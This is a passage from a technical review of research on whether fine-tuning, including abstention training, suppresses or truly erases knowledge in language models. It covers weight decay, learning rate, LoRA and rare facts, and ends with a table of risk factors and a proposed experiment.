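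The theory of the fast change is less complete. Higher-level rules took longer to disappear from the output. The time was proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of expansions that remain and ℓ is the level. With three expansions left, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues argue that deleting a higher-level rule changes the next-token probabilities less, which gives a weaker training signal. Their check with a simplified model supported this only at the bottom level.

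### Weight decay and a pull toward the original weights

Weight decay is a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. On its own, it moves the weights most of the way to zero in about

1/(ηλ) steps

With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, that is a million steps. In the grammar experiments, strong weight decay did not change how quickly suppression happened, but it made erasure happen sooner, after roughly this many steps.

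Weight decay also limits how much a low learning rate protects the rules. Cutting η tenfold makes random drift take a hundred times longer to erase them, but weight decay only ten times longer. In the example, random drift would then need 100 million steps and weight decay only 10 million.

The team also tried pulling the weights back toward their pre-fine-tuning values. This too left suppression almost unchanged, because a small change in the weights is enough to change the output. A weak pull delayed the decay of the representations, and a strong one prevented it for the whole run.

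Experiments with facts don't match these results well. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model new facts, its accuracy on old ones ended at 78.0 percent. Pulling the weights toward their earlier values raised this to only 80.9 percent. With their best weight decay setting, λ = 50 and a learning rate of 0.00005, the formula predicts erasure after about 400 steps. Yet accuracy ended at 80.4 percent, slightly higher than without the decay.

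The pull may have had only a weak effect in the factual experiment because learning the new facts itself disturbed the old ones, and a pull strong enough to prevent this also stopped the model from learning. The grammar models had nothing new to learn, so random drift was the main threat to what they had already learned. The weight decay result is harder to explain, and it suggests that 1/(ηλ) is a poor predictor of when a model will lose facts.

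### English, French and computer code

For a test with ordinary language, Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100 of fine-tuning.

The model's representations of French began to deteriorate after about step 100. The team measured this by comparing the activations for a French sentence with those for the same sentence with its words shuffled. If the two are similar, the model has lost much of its representation of how the words fit together. French context also stopped helping the model predict English sentences, although it had earlier helped as much as English context did.

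When retrained on both languages, a copy of the model from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, but copies from step 1,000 onward needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. The original training took 100,000 steps with batches of the same size, so fine-tuning for 1 percent as many steps removed most of the advantage of having learned French before. The time between suppression and loss was much shorter than in the grammar experiments, and short enough to matter for ordinary fine-tuning. An English–Turkish model behaved similarly.

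The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of indentation or text formatting. They found a similar gap only in some cases.

### What does not carry over to abstention

A deleted grammar rule differs from a fact in ways that could make either one easier to lose. Each rule applies to a vast number of training sequences, whereas a fact may have appeared in only a few. Other knowledge also depends on the rule, while few other answers depend on a fact such as the capital of Australia.

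The training also differs. The deleted rules and the French sentences were absent from fine-tuning, while abstention training usually includes some known questions with their answers, which should help keep the mechanism for retrieving stored facts in use. But abstention training also trains the model directly on the questions it is supposed to refuse, and the grammar experiments included no comparable training.

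All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which keeps updating the weights for as long as it runs. In reinforcement learning, the reward signal fades once a model refuses almost everything, so further training should cause less random movement of the weights. This may be one reason the answers in Che and colleagues' collapsed models lasted so long.

### Evidence of real loss in factual models

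The closest parallel involving facts comes from Palit and colleagues, who trained models on new facts rather than on abstention. They split the change in a small transformer's activations for old facts into a shift shared by all the facts and a remainder specific to each one. The shared shift grew quickly and later shrank, while the remainder grew slowly and eventually became larger than the shift. Subtracting the shared part from the model's output scores removed the sudden collapse in accuracy but left a slow decline.

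That slow decline is good evidence of real loss, and something similar appeared in OLMo 2 1B. After fine-tuning on invented people, removing the strongest direction of change from the weights undid most of the collapse but left a slow decline. After fine-tuning on real products, the same step restored most of the missing answers. The cause differs from the one in the grammar. In the simplified model, each old fact gradually drifted toward the answers of the new facts it most resembled, so the drift was systematic rather than random.

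Palit and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate deepened the early collapse in accuracy, but part of the extra loss reversed as training continued. A sharp fall in accuracy at a high learning rate therefore doesn't show how much the model has permanently lost.

Kaplan and colleagues measured answers and activations while teaching a model 10,000 invented places. Some had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Learning the city-like names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for the codes. With a million invented places, the drops were 39 and 4 points.

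The model's activations for real places changed by about 11 percent when it learned the city-like names and 5 percent when it learned the codes. With the city-like names, the activations also moved relative to one another, which is harder to undo than if they had all shifted in the same way. But Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the damage may have affected the model's ability to recall the facts rather than the facts themselves.

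Repeated rounds of fine-tuning can eliminate almost all correct answers without removing every trace of the facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another. The model ended up answering 1 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly when they taught each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46 percent when they used 24 varied examples for each fact.

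How well the model retained an earlier fact depended mostly on the training data for the later ones. In a separate test, the team taught a fact and then ten others. Accuracy on the original fact was about 8 or 9 percent when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44 to 48 percent when they came as varied examples. How the team had taught the original fact hardly mattered.

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. In 54 cases among facts taught by repetition, the model failed every question about a fact, yet the sentence kept a median of 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact. This doesn't look like complete erasure, though some of the remaining gain may reflect familiarity with the style of sentence, and knowledge of a fact loses most of its practical value when the model can't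 answer any question about it.

Other studies found that knowledge can survive a great deal of training. Zheng and colleagues recovered 96 percent of old answers after 62,500 steps of fine-tuning on new facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a decoder to write text from the activations of each layer in models that had undergone unlearning. It found that most unlearning methods had blocked the knowledge at the output but left it in the activations, although some of the text can come from the decoder rather than the activations. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) treats answers that turn from correct to wrong during fine-tuning as failures to access stored knowledge. Its remedy is to keep the model's word probabilities on general facts close to those of the original model.

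### Full updates and low-rank updates

Developers often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. If they keep the added weights separate, they can remove them and recover the original model exactly, so no knowledge is permanently lost. The model may still lose access to its knowledge while the added weights are in place.

Studies disagree about whether LoRA causes less forgetting than updating all the weights. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when BERT, an older language model, learned several classification tasks in turn, average forgetting was 0.6 percent with LoRA and 19.9 percent with full updates. But the LoRA models also finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5 percent compared with 64.5 percent, so they may have forgotten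 less partly because they learned less.

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with LoRA when the model learns about the same amount from each. Across four multiple-choice question sets, full fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 549 new answers and made it forget 703 old ones, while LoRA taught it 551 and made it forget 705. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, LoRA did slightly better at a similar level of learning, with 81 to 83 percent accuracy on old facts, compared with 78 percent for full fine-tuning.

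The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. When *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning using only the best learning rate for each, it reproduced an earlier finding that LoRA "learns less and forgets less". When it varied the rate, it could always find a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than the LoRA model. None of these comparisons shows whether the forgotten answers were still in the weights.

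Restricting training to certain layers may not prevent forgetting either. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that learning new facts mostly changes the feed-forward layers and leaves attention patterns stable. But when Kaplan and colleagues trained different parts of a model separately, forgetting rose with the number of new facts learned, regardless of which part they trained.

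### Rare facts and weakly known facts

Rare facts seem likely to disappear first. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes how, during a model's original training, later batches of unrelated text overwrite rare facts, while common facts last because they keep appearing in the training data.

Evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 biological terms whose database codes a model already knew. The model got 24 of the codes wrong during fine-tuning, but how often a term appeared in published text didn't predict which ones. With 43 terms, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Including a term in the training data helped the model retain its code.

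How firmly the model knows a fact may be a better guide to whether it will forget it. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, when the model learned new facts, its accuracy fell by about 13 points on facts it had answered correctly under every prompt. It fell by about 21 points, from 64 to 43 percent, on facts it had answered correctly under only some prompts. When the training contained only well-known facts, accuracy on this second group ended at about 60 percent, so lucky answers before training can't explain most of the 21-point drop.

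Results differed for the most weakly known facts. Training only on well-known facts cut accuracy on them from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent, while adding new facts to the training kept it near 14 percent. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising easy questions made the answers to harder ones more difficult to recall.

A rare fact may also be stored but hard to recall even before fine-tuning. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that models had encoded rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but were worse at recalling them. If abstention training makes recall harder still, these facts could seem erased even though they are still stored.

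### Which abstention runs carry more risk

Almost all of the measurements come from other kinds of training, so their application to abstention is mostly inference.

| Feature of the run | What researchers measured | For abstention training |
|---|---|---|
| Many training steps | Late loss of grammar rules and French, and slow erosion of facts | Mostly inferred, though Che and colleagues measured a small late fall in accuracy |
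| High learning rate | Much earlier loss of grammar rules | Inferred |
| Strong weight decay | Earlier loss of grammar rules, but no added loss of facts at Kaplan and colleagues' best setting | Inferred, with conflicting evidence |
| New facts in the training data | Lower accuracy on old facts and rearranged activations | Inferred |
| Unknown questions that closely resemble known ones | More forgetting when new names resembled old ones | Inferred |
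| One refusal sentence repeated throughout | Repeated statements of new facts hid earlier facts, which left traces | Inferred, and more likely to suppress answers than erase them |
| Full updates instead of LoRA | Conflicting results, based on answers alone | Inferred, with weak support |
| Rare or weakly known facts | Larger falls for partly known facts, but no clear effect of rarity | Inferred, and the answers may only be harder to recall |

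Developers could test the predictions about training length and learning rate by saving copies of a model throughout abstention training and giving each copy a forced-answer test on known and never-known questions. They would then repeat the run at half the learning rate. Accuracy on the known questions should start to decline after about four times as many steps if random drift is erasing the answers, or about twice as many if the cause is a steady push in one direction.
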